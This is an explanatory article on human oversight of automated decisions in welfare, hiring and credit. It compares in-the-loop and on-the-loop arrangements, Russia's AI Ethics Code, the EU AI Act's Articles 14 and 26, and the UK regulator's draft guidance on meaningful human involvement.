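# Human oversight of AI systems and the right to cancel automated decisions

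## What human oversight means and why it is demanded

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements by which people watch, correct, cancel or stop what it does. Codes of AI ethics, some of which call it "supervision", call for such oversight, as do European data protection law and the EU's AI Act of 2024. These demands mainly concern systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a diagnosis or a welfare payment.

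*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as an error threshold or a legal standard. Intervening means acting on what the comparison shows. Oversight in this framework is also deliberate, in that an organisation assigns it to particular people and trains them for it, so a clerk who spots a mistake by chance is not exercising oversight.

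Interventions differ in timing and scope. An override replaces or rejects the system's output before it takes effect. A cancellation undoes an automated decision already made. A stop function halts the whole system but does not by itself undo its earlier decisions.

### One wrong refusal under three arrangements

Suppose a public agency that pays income support uses an automated system to determine eligibility. The software company that developed the system is the provider, and the agency that uses it to make decisions is the deployer. The system compares each application with tax and payroll records and produces a decision to grant or refuse support. It does this 100,000 times a year, or about 400 times every working day.

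One applicant, a warehouse worker, lost her job in March. Her employer paid out her unused holiday in April, and the payroll record shows the money as ordinary wages, so the system treats her as still employed and refuses her claim. She is the affected person, the one the agency's decision is about. A staff member could clear this up in a few minutes by phoning the employer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, lists conflicts between declared and recorded income among the cases that a welfare system should pass to a person. It also warns that a system might not do so, even when its uncertainty is high, unless someone has built in a way to hand the case over.

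What happens to her depends on where in the process the agency has placed its staff. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), from an expert group set up by the European Commission, defines three arrangements and is the source of the usual terms for them.

With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle, and in the strict form a person acts on every decision. The system's refusal of an application is only a proposal, which goes to an overseer, the employee assigned to check the system's decisions. The overseer can read the file and override the refusal before it affects the applicant. Nevada planned a similar process for unemployment benefits, described in AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). An AI tool would draft a ruling from hearing transcripts and documents, and a human referee would review each draft, then sign or revise it.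 The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is enough to read a draft but leaves little time to check it against a transcript.

With a human on the loop, decisions take effect automatically while a person monitors the system and can step in. The refusal letter goes out that evening. The overseer sees refusal rates by day and by district, and one wrong refusal among 400 decisions does not visibly change them. If the warehouse had closed and laid off sixty people, sixty similar refusals in a week might have shown up in the rates, and the overseer could have stopped the system and cancelled the whole batch. Because hers is a single case, the applicant has to complain. Her complaint leads to human intervention, which is a person's review of an automated decision after it has taken effect, and the review may lead to a cancellation.

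With a human in command, people decide whether and how to use the system. The agency's directors might learn from the yearly figures that reviewers reverse many refusals, and decide that the system may grant claims but must send every refusal to staff. That would help next year's applicants but not the warehouse worker, whose case is only counted in the totals. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary on the AI Act published by In Principle, gives a similar example of a system that awards pay rises. People in command would check that the overall pattern respects some level of parity, but would not intervene in individual awards.

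An organisation can run all three at once, and most large ones probably should. The expert group's 2019 guidelines acknowledge that a human in the loop is in many cases neither possible nor desirable, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) concludes that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. Gaube and colleagues likewise combine three layers of oversight: someone corrects single outputs in real time, someone watches for drift across many cases and retrains the system, and someone enforces legal and contractual duties.

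The phrase "human in the loop" can describe a person who makes the decision or one who only receives a copy. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the image to remotely operated machines, where sensors send signals to a controller and instructions go back to the motors. A person in that circuit steers the machine. The image fits a benefits decision poorly because there is no such return path, and in ordinary speech "keeping someone in the loop" only means keeping them informed. It is safer to ask what the person can see, when they can act, and whether their actions change anything.

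### Four reasons for wanting a person there

The most obvious reason to demand human oversight is that automated systems make mistakes. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. People can notice facts that a system's designers never thought to include. Experiments are needed to show how often they do, and EDPS cautions that the prospect of a human check can tempt an organisation to release a poor system and skimp on testing it.

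Respect is a different kind of reason for human oversight. On this view, someone who stands to lose her income is entitled to put her case to another person who can understand it, even if the decision against her turns out to be right.

Oversight also makes a named person answerable for what a system does, since nobody can discipline software or call it before an inquiry. This reason is easy to abuse. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but EDPS recounts that many passed them on without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Gaube and colleagues call the general danger an illusion of control, in which the overseer carries the responsibility but lacks the means to prevent the harm.

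The last reason is that refusing someone benefits is an exercise of state power, and citizens have grounds to ask that someone accountable to them make that decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult an algorithmic risk score at sentencing but held that the score may not be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Huq also cites psychological research, since disputed, in which people who felt that officials had treated them fairly were more willing to comply afterwards.

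The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an influential account of what it takes for someone to be truly responsible for an automated decision. It requires meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, for which they set two conditions. First, the system must respond to the human reasons that bear on the case, a condition they call tracking. Second, it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one designer or user who understands its capacities and accepts responsibility for its effects.

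The agency's system fails the tracking condition in the warehouse worker's case. The income limit exists to exclude people who have earnings to live on, and any caseworker would say that a final holiday payment is no sign of a current job, but the system's output does not change with that fact. Whether the agency meets the tracing condition depends on its staff. An overseer who signs hundreds of proposals a day without knowing how the system processes payroll records does not meet it. Having a person at every step does not guarantee that a system meets either condition, and a fully automatic system could in principle meet both. The account is therefore more demanding than a rule that requires a human in the loop, and harder to audit. Wilson and colleagues cite the philosopher Linda Eggert's doubts about the popular notion of meaningful human control in lethal systems, which concern compliance,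 dignity and responsibility. They see the same three problems in healthcare and finance.

### Does respect require a human decision?

Huq accepts that automated decisions can wrong people but denies that a general right to a human decision is the remedy. The argument concerns decisions about benefits or coercion that a state makes in bulk, with enough past data for useful predictions.

The word "dignity" is too vague to settle whether people are owed human oversight. One survey found American Supreme Court justices using it in five senses. The law also does not always require personal participation, since a legislature can change everyone's entitlements without hearing each person. Obscure reasoning is not unique to machines either, as a defendant without legal training already finds the criminal courts about as baffling as an algorithm.

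Huq disputes the factual assumption that people feel more respected by a human decision-maker. In a mass system, the human is often a hurried official who ranks each applicant in minutes. The applicant must describe her failings to a powerful stranger who may dislike her or people like her. A machine is impersonal and does not judge her, and that may be more dignified for welfare claimants, whom others already stigmatise. Huq also warns against basing a rule on a single rescued case such as Taylor's. A human check on every output may add more errors than it removes, so the rule should depend on the whole mix of wrong decisions a system produces.

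Huq argues that people should instead have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the tool must not be trained on flawed data and must meet its industry's common performance standards. The right would also cover due process, privacy and equality. Huq would not let machines decide questions with a moral component or cases where there is nothing sensible to predict. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses the proposal, arguing that people should get better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them.

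The reply is that being heard has a value apart from accuracy. Huq fairly sets out several versions of this argument. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw holds that people need to explain and justify what they have done, and that denying them the chance to do so denies their self-worth. T.R.S. Allan goes further, arguing that the law can claim a citizen's allegiance only if it lets her take part as a morally responsible equal. Lawrence Solum argues that a right to participate has grounds that can't be reduced to accuracy or cost. In a footnote, Huq admits that he may not have a complete response to Allan, and says only that the idea is not compelling as a general matter.

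That is a large concession, because Allan's claim is the one that better calibration cannot answer. The point about the hurried official is also weaker than it looks, because agencies' frequent failure to give people a hearing is a reason to give them a proper one. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments that start from how badly humans decide. They maintain that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which comparing human and machine flaws leaves out.

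Still, Huq is right about a good deal. The tools he had in mind in 2020 mostly turned records into predictions. Systems like Nevada's can work through a transcript of what a claimant said, so a machine might now understand the warehouse worker's explanation about her holiday pay and correct the refusal. That would remove much of the accuracy argument for a human listener, but she would still have an interest in answering to a person. That interest calls for a person she can reach once the refusal arrives, who has time to listen and the power to cancel it. It does not obviously call for a person in every decision, since most of the agency's applicants, and certainly those whose claims it grants, may never want to speak to anyone.

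Some scholars have moved in roughly this direction. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the existing right has failed on all counts, from accuracy to dignity, and looks for human involvement before, after and above the loop. Shany (2023) approaches the question by examining how new human rights have won recognition, which took moral claims and an analysis of the problem but also broad political support.

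European law adopted the right long before anyone had settled its justification. Huq traces it to France's 1978 law on data files and civil liberties, which barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on automatic processing that profiles their personality, and applied the same ban to administrative decisions. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 then required member states to create a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects that is based solely on automated processing of data meant to evaluate a person. That right had little practical effect, and Huq found little evidence of why the drafters had wanted it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, binds companies and many public bodies directly and is enforced with fines. Its Article 22 keeps the right, with exceptions for contracts, for explicit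 consent and for processing that EU or national law authorises. Like the directive, it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If an overseer at the benefits agency gives each refusal a meaningful review, the refusals fall outside Article 22, so the agency has a legal motive to say that its overseers review refusals meaningfully.

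## What comprehensive supervision requires in ethics codes and law

To show that its overseers review refusals meaningfully, an agency needs an account of what oversight includes. Article 22 of the GDPR gives hardly any detail. The ethics codes that companies, governments and international bodies adopted between 2019 and 2021 give somewhat more. The EU's AI Act gives much more, though its oversight rules do not apply yet. Russia's code is a useful place to start because one short clause contains almost every element in the other texts and most of the loopholes.

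### Clause 3.1 of Russia's AI Ethics Code

Major Russian companies signed the *AI Ethics Code* in October 2021. It addresses "AI actors", who include developers, customers, data suppliers, operators and people who draft AI regulations. Under clause 3.1, these actors should ensure comprehensive human supervision of any AI system, to an extent that depends on the system's purpose. They should also ensure transparency and make it possible for a person to cancel or prevent significant decisions, where this is reasonably applicable.

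The Code requires supervision of "any AI system", which includes both a film recommender and the income-support system that refused the warehouse worker. But the Code doesn't define an AI system and refers readers to international acts and technical regulations for its terms. An agency could argue that software which only compares an application with payroll records is ordinary rule-based software and falls outside the clause.

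The extent of supervision depends on the system's purpose, so an organisation may supervise a recommender system lightly. However, a system's purpose is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. For example, an agency may describe its system as a tool for sorting claims, which sounds clerical even when the sorting determines whether claimants can pay their rent.

The clause gives two examples of supervision: recording significant human decisions at all stages of the system's life, or keeping records of how the system operates. A record of human decisions would show who approved the rule that any wage payment means a current job. An operating log would show which payroll entry triggered the refusal in April. Anyone investigating the case would want both, but the clause introduces the examples with "for instance" and joins them with "or", so an AI actor can comply by doing one, or arguably neither.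 The clause sets no retention period, nor does it require anyone to read the logs, which provide no supervision if unread.

"Transparency of AI systems use" could mean only telling people that AI is in use. Clause 2.5 encourages AI actors to tell people this when a system affects human rights or critical areas of life, and to let users end the interaction. Neither clause entitles the warehouse worker to learn that she was refused because of a holiday payment, and without knowing that, she may not know what to contest.

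The next element is the opportunity for "cancellation by a person and (or) prevention". Prevention would cover an override or a stop function. Because of the "(or)", an agency whose staff check every refusal before it goes out could comply even if it had no way to undo mistaken refusals that they miss. The person who cancels can be anyone, such as an overseer, a manager or an engineer. Under the clause, organisations should be able to cancel decisions, but the affected person has no right to demand that they do so.

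The decisions covered are those that are "socially and legally significant". Strictly, a decision must be both, and the Russian original also says "and", so this is not a translation error. A refusal of income support clearly meets both conditions, but a platform that makes a small trader's listings hard to find may ruin the business without changing anyone's legal position. In practice, the AI actor decides what counts as significant.

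The phrase "at any stage of their life cycle" rules out the common excuse that developers will add the controls after the pilot. But it refers to the life cycle of the system rather than the decision, so it does not settle whether someone can still cancel a refusal after a year, or what happens to old refusals once the agency has retired the software.

### The dispute over "reasonably applicable"

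In August 2022, Ludmila Bogatyreva, head of digital solutions at the Polylog agency, criticized the Code's vague wording in TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*. She cited the provision that human supervision should exist where "reasonably applicable" and asked what the criteria were. She said that general guidelines are important, but the market needs clearer and more specific rules.

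She was right that the criteria are missing but slightly wrong about what the phrase qualifies. In the Russian original, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, a semicolon separates the two requirements, and the phrase comes at the end of the second. The code therefore requires supervision of every system, and the exception applies only to transparency and cancellation. This is worse for affected people than the version she criticised, because keeping logs can satisfy the unconditional requirement, while the one that could correct a wrong decision is conditional.

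TASS printed no reply from the Code's supporters, but they could point to clause 2.1, which says the effort an AI actor makes should be proportional to the risk, judged by how likely a harm is and how large it could be. One fixed threshold would be far too strict for a route planner or far too lax for a benefits system. The preamble also allows sectoral documents to fill in the details.

*The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024) later came closest to an official position. Its chief editor, Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank, chairs the commission that implements the Code. The book treats the right to challenge an AI decision as fundamental but "not universal". Developers can leave out a challenge procedure where a mistake has no serious consequences, as with film recommendations. Where a system only gives advice, such a procedure would make it less efficient for little benefit. The book also cites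 the Debevoise Data Strategy & Security Group's view that human review of every AI decision a user disagrees with could hold back innovation. Some of the experts it quotes would let people challenge any AI decision, others only legally significant ones, and one wants complete logging and a human to hear the challenge.

Proportionality explains why the threshold has to vary, but not why the drafters could not list the factors that change it. The 2024 book more or less lists them when it points to legal significance and direct effects on how people live. Another of its reasons is dangerous, because it accepts that complex algorithms and large amounts of data may make a challenge procedure hard to build. This is harmless for traffic forecasts, the book's example, but for credit or welfare it would excuse exactly those systems whose mistakes are hardest to find. The AI actors who judge what is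 reasonable are also the ones who would have to pay for the reviews. Bogatyreva has the stronger argument on this point.

The same book reports an Alan Turing Institute survey that asked people in Britain what would make them more comfortable with AI. 59% chose procedures for appealing decisions, and 44% chose more human involvement. The survey doesn't show whether Russians feel similarly, but if they do, clause 3.1 is weakest on appeals, the protection they value more.

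### What the Code's legal status leaves out, and what the Bank of Russia adds

The Code is voluntary, and its signatories agree only to follow recommendations. Its official site, also titled *AI Ethics Code*, lists 1,294 signatories. A signatory should appoint an ethics officer, preferably on joining or within two months, and membership may count in its favour when it seeks support. The Code contains no penalties. It applies only to matters that law and technical regulation do not already cover, and only to civilian systems, which excludes the weapons that gave rise to the debate over meaningful human control.

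No general statute backed clause 3.1 when Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025) surveyed Russia's rules in *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*, although a draft law on AI systems had gone out for public discussion that February. All three work at Sberbank, and they describe Russia's mixture of statutes, ethics codes and technical standards as a balance between innovation and protection. For now, clause 3.1 is mainly a public promise that customers and journalists can hold a signatory to.

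In July 2025 the Bank of Russia issued a more concrete code for lenders, insurers and other financial firms, the *Кодекс этики в сфере разработки и применения искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (a code of ethics for AI in the financial market). It is also only a recommendation. Stanislav Korop, then acting head of the bank's financial technology department, defended this choice in the bank's *Five principles for using AI* (2025), calling soft regulation the most appropriate option for the Russian market at this stage.

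Its main addition is that the affected person can request human intervention, which clause 3.1 does not provide for. A client should be able to deal with an employee instead of an AI system, and an employee should review an AI decision if the client asks, for example after a loan application is rejected. However, the code sets no deadline for the review and does not require the employee to be senior enough to change the result.

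Firms should also explain what a client has to do for the AI to decide whether to provide a service. They may withhold this explanation if they have reasonable grounds to think it would make the AI less effective, presumably because applicants could learn to game a credit model. But a client may then have to ask for a review without knowing which fact to correct.

A firm's staff should control the decisions made by systems that the firm rates as high-risk. The rating factors include the number of clients, how explainable the decisions are, and the losses or reputational damage the firm might suffer. None of them directly measures how badly a wrong decision could hurt a single client. A bank could follow the list faithfully, concentrate its oversight where the bank itself is exposed, and give less attention to a small-loans model that occasionally ruins a client.

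Another provision worth copying is that staff should be able to take over significant functions when the AI is temporarily unavailable. A firm whose staff cannot do this will be reluctant to stop its system, even if its overseers have the formal power to do so.

### How four international texts differ

Four other texts from the same period have had more influence abroad. The European Commission's expert group published its guidelines in 2019. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. In September 2021, an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms for "new generation" AI. None is binding. All four call for people to remain in control, but they differ on how much of that control people may give up.

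UNESCO goes furthest in reserving decisions for people. It says that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and that a human should make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. Judging decisions by their consequences is harder than applying a list of decision types, but probably fairer. The agency can repay the warehouse worker's missed support but can't give her back a flat she lost in the meantime, so a refusal that looks reversible in the agency's files may not be reversible for her.

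The EU guidelines do not reserve any class of decisions for humans in their oversight passage, although they mention the data protection right against solely automated decisions. They let people choose when to use a system. The passage, which *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, suggests deciding against AI in a particular situation, setting levels of human discretion, or making sure that someone can override a decision. China's norms do not list reserved decisions either, but they guarantee humans full power to decide for themselves. In the OECD principles, human oversight is only one example of the safeguards that AI actors should adopt. The 2024 revision replaced the phrase "capacity for human determination", which came closer to requiring that a person decide, with "human agency and oversight". It also extended the safeguards to misuse and to uses outside the intended purpose.

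The Chinese text has the most emphatic wording on the power to stop a system. It allows humans to decline an AI service, withdraw from an interaction at any time, and suspend the system's operation at any time, but it does not specify which humans hold each power. A benefits claimant can decline or withdraw but can hardly have a right to switch off a national payments system, so the power to suspend must belong to someone else. The norms do require suppliers to prepare emergency mechanisms and to help the relevant parties intervene lawfully.

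If a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, the OECD's 2024 text says that mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, to override, repair or decommission it safely. It again does not specify who should operate them. Unlike the other texts, the EU guidelines and UNESCO's text give a role to people outside the organisation. Under the guidelines, public enforcers must be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandate, and UNESCO includes inclusive public oversight as well as individual oversight. Outside oversight matters in a case like Robodebt, where the managers who could have stopped the scheme also set the targets.

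The drafters were least frank about efficiency. UNESCO at least addresses it openly, saying that people may choose to rely on AI for reasons of efficacy and may cede control in limited contexts, but that the choice and the responsibility remain theirs. Under the EU guidelines, organisations should test more where oversight is weaker, document trade-offs between requirements, and not proceed with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The OECD calls for safeguards that suit the context and the state of the art, which is broad enough to allow for cost without mentioning it. China's sentence on control has no efficiency exception, which makes it the strictest on paper, but it comes with no procedure, so it is hard to tell what an operator would have to do differently.

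Russia's text is the most permissive of the five on this point because "reasonably applicable" leaves room for any objection based on cost. It is stricter on moral responsibility, which clause 3.2 forbids handing to a machine.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act turns these aspirations into duties, but its oversight rules cover only high-risk AI. This includes the tools that public authorities use to decide on benefits, and many that rank job applicants or assess credit. The rules would cover the warehouse worker's agency but not a film recommender.

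The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as it stood after a July 2026 amendment, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain despite the Act's other requirements. It must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

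The system must reach the deployer in a state that enables the overseer to do five things:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
3. interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
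4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Suppose the provider has warned the agency that the system cannot tell holiday pay from wages. An overseer who knows this, and who can see that "employed" rests on a single payment in April, has what she needs to override the refusal. If her screen shows only the word "refuse", she lacks the third ability and can make little use of the fourth. The fifth, halting the system, requires more than a stop button, because halting a benefits system could leave thousands of people unpaid. A safe state must therefore include some way for staff to carry on, much as the Bank of Russia recommends.

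The five abilities in Article 14 apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that some of them need not apply in full. The article does not require an overseer to look at every decision, and it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Overseers who are aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it. "Reverse" could cover the cancellation of a decision already made, but the power belongs to the overseer, and Article 14 gives the affected person no right to invoke it.

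A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which is recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception could remove the second check where people need it most, because a false match in these fields can lead to detention or deportation.

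Article 14 mostly places duties on providers, and Article 26(2) sets the matching duty for deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The consolidated text in *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July 2026 amendment left this wording unchanged.

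The deployer decides how many people oversee the system and how much time they have, since Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. If one overseer had to check all 400 of the agency's daily decisions, an eight-hour day would leave 72 seconds for each. A court might well find that an overseer with so little time lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum staffing level or review time that an agency could use to plan its budget.

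The rest of Article 26 covers some of what Russia's clause leaves out. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a benefits dispute, because a claimant whose appeal comes up in the eighth month could find that the agency has lawfully deleted the record of why the system refused her.

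None of this applies yet. High-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and credit were due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect a week earlier, postponed that date. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The annotated copy of *Article 14* on an independent AI Act website now gives 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* lists machinery, toys and lifts among those products, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the delay for them is one year.

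The same regulation softened the duty of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff, including overseers, understand AI sufficiently. They must now take measures to support the development of that understanding. The specific training requirement in Article 26(2) remains, but until December 2027 the agency can assign an untrained overseer to the system without breaching that requirement. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

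### A checklist

Someone setting up oversight can combine these texts, taking the strongest provision from each, but they need evidence that the arrangement works for their particular system. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams tend to offer an organisational chart as proof that they comply with Article 26(2). A chart can show who reports to whom, but not whether anyone on it can read the system's output or has ever overridden it. The EDPS warns that just including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, often because the implementation is poor or the person lacks control over the system.

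The questions below cover more than any single text requires. For example, either kind of record satisfies Clause 3.1, but an organisation that wants to find out what went wrong should keep both.

| Item | Questions to answer for each system | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does a central register list the system, its purpose and the significant decisions it affects? If the organisation treats it as low-risk, who approved the written reason? | Clause 3.1 of Russia's Code; Bank of Russia; IAPP |
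| People | Who oversees it, by name? What do they know about its typical errors? Do two people separately check any biometric match? | AI Act, Articles 14(5) and 26(2) |
| Powers | Can the overseer override an output, cancel a decision already made and stop the system? Can an affected person get an employee to review a decision? | AI Act, Article 14(4); clause 3.1; Bank of Russia |
| Information | Can the overseer see the facts behind an output? Do affected people know that AI took part, and which facts they could correct? | AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26(11), though neither requires the last point |
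| Records | Do the records show what the system did and what people decided? Will they outlast the period for complaints and appeals? | Clause 3.1; AI Act, Article 26(6), with a longer period where appeals need it |
| Resources | How many minutes does an overseer have for each case? Who does the work while the system is stopped? | AI Act, Article 26(2), on support; Bank of Russia |

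## Which decisions need a person, and when the person must act

People who fill in a register of significant decisions need to be able to tell which decisions belong there. The most practical test comes from *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The special rules on automated decisions apply only if the system is making a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and it is solely automated. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect or an effect of similar weight, and solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it.

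The ADM guidance is not yet final. The ICO updated the draft on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May, and its list of guidance in development gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. On 30 September the Information Commission took over the ICO's work, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published under the new body's name on 13 November, still describes the ADM guidance as forthcoming. Organisations can plan around the draft, since much of it repeats the regulator's older advice, but some details will probably change.

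### Is it a decision?

The ICO treats a decision as a conclusion that follows some consideration or analysis and may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. A system that only applies a rule someone has already set does not make a decision. For example, if a website rejects a type of payment card that the business has chosen not to accept, the business made the decision. A lettings platform does make a decision if it weighs a person's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour before barring them from expensive properties, because it forms a judgement about that person.

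The ICO's *Key findings*, part of a report on recruitment, makes the same distinction. Employers often begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and automatically filter out anyone who answers no. The ICO does not treat the result as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the applicant.

This exclusion is risky because crude rules are the most likely to give the wrong result in an unusual case. The system that refused the warehouse worker may follow one fixed rule, that anyone with wages on the payroll record has a job. The agency could then argue that the staff who wrote the rule made the decision long ago, so none of the protections apply. Robodebt's central calculation, which spread a year's income evenly over fortnights, was nearly as simple as this rule.

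The agency's argument should probably fail because the benefits system infers from a payment in April that the claimant is employed, whereas a job applicant who says she has no right to work has supplied that fact herself. The inference is an analysis of the claimant's personal information, and it can be wrong in a way that a rule about payment cards cannot. The draft does not draw the line exactly between supplied and inferred facts, but the final version would be better if it did.

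### Is it significant?

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights. Refusing a benefit or issuing a fine does this. A decision has an effect of similar weight if it changes a person's circumstances, opportunities or choices as much as a legal effect would. For example, automatically refusing an online credit application can have such an effect. A benefit award qualifies on both grounds, because the amount also affects whether the claimant can pay the rent. A film recommendation usually qualifies on neither, even though it is fully automated.

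Whether freezing a bank account has a significant effect depends on the customer. Someone with savings elsewhere may barely notice a two-day freeze over suspected fraud, while someone whose wages and rent pass through the account may miss a payment. The bank often can't tell these customers apart. In such cases, the ICO advises organisations to apply the legal safeguards to everyone, unless they are confident that they can accurately separate those who will suffer a significant effect from those who won't. Few organisations know that much about their customers, so in practice this advice brings many borderline systems under the rules.

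For doubtful cases, the draft lists the areas of life to consider: money, work, health, education, housing, essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. Of these, organisations are most likely to overlook behaviour. In one of the draft's examples, an online game profiles children as they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. The ICO thinks this is likely to count as a significant effect, even though the game doesn't refuse the children anything.

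The general rules cover favourable decisions as well as adverse ones. For police and other law enforcement bodies, the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) uses a narrower definition that covers only adverse effects. The wider definition can protect benefits claimants, although an agency might prefer the narrower one because few claimants want a person to reconsider their award. An award can be too low, or so high that the agency later demands the money back, and the claimant may not notice either mistake when the letter arrives.

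### Is it solely automated?

Most disputes concern the third question. The UK GDPR is Britain's version of the EU regulation, and under its section on *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Human involvement here means a person's part in making the decision before it takes effect. According to the ICO's draft, the person should:

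1. assess the decision at a point where the assessment can actually affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence that outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to change it;
4. have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive. The organisation should also keep a record of what the person did. The ICO wants organisations to consider how much a decision relies on profiling, because a reviewer may struggle to explain or challenge a complex profile.

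In the draft's example of a decision that is not solely automated, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. By contrast, a factory's system makes solely automated decisions when it predicts each worker's productivity and sets the pay for every shift without anyone reviewing the result.

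In the lateness example, if the manager issues a warning every time the system raises a flag, her authority to do otherwise has no visible effect. A record of flags she dismissed, perhaps because the clock was faulty or the buses were on strike, would be better evidence of that authority. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority argued in a March 2025 draft that assessors need genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must also use it when a case warrants it.

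Spot checks fail the tests because the law applies to each decision separately. If an overseer at the benefits agency carefully reviews 20 of the day's 400 decisions, only those 20 have meaningful human involvement. If the overseer picks files at random, there is a one in twenty chance that anyone will look at the warehouse worker's file. The agency may still learn a good deal from the sample about how often the system goes wrong, but the sample does not change the legal position of the people outside it.

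The person must also act at the right time. In another of the draft's examples, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person reviews a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. This review is human intervention, but it comes too late to count as involvement. Designing the system comes too early, because a designer cannot alter a particular person's result. Merely typing in the data doesn't count either.

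### How employers misjudge their own systems

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about how they use automation in hiring. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. Most had thought they were not, and described their tools as decision support because a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went through to the next stage.

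The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the same report, describes how this goes wrong. A tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and a manager can open everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The red rejections are solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button.

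The same hiring round can contain both human and automated decisions. A person weighed the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but the rejected candidate was judged on the score alone. An employer auditing its process should look at the rejections, because the files of the people it hired will all show human judgement. In particular, it should check whether anyone opened the rejected candidates' answers and for how long.

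Managers work this way to save time. One company in the report receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles, and spending five minutes on each would take more than 800 hours. The ICO recognises that recruitment tools are designed to reduce human labour. It found the tension between efficiency and review most noticeable when employers rejected people.

Employers who mistakenly believed that a person was making their hiring decisions did not tell candidates that the decisions were automated or put the required safeguards in place. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which they could build on. The ICO now gives employers the choice of involving a person meaningfully in each decision about each candidate, or accepting that the decisions are automated and applying the safeguards.

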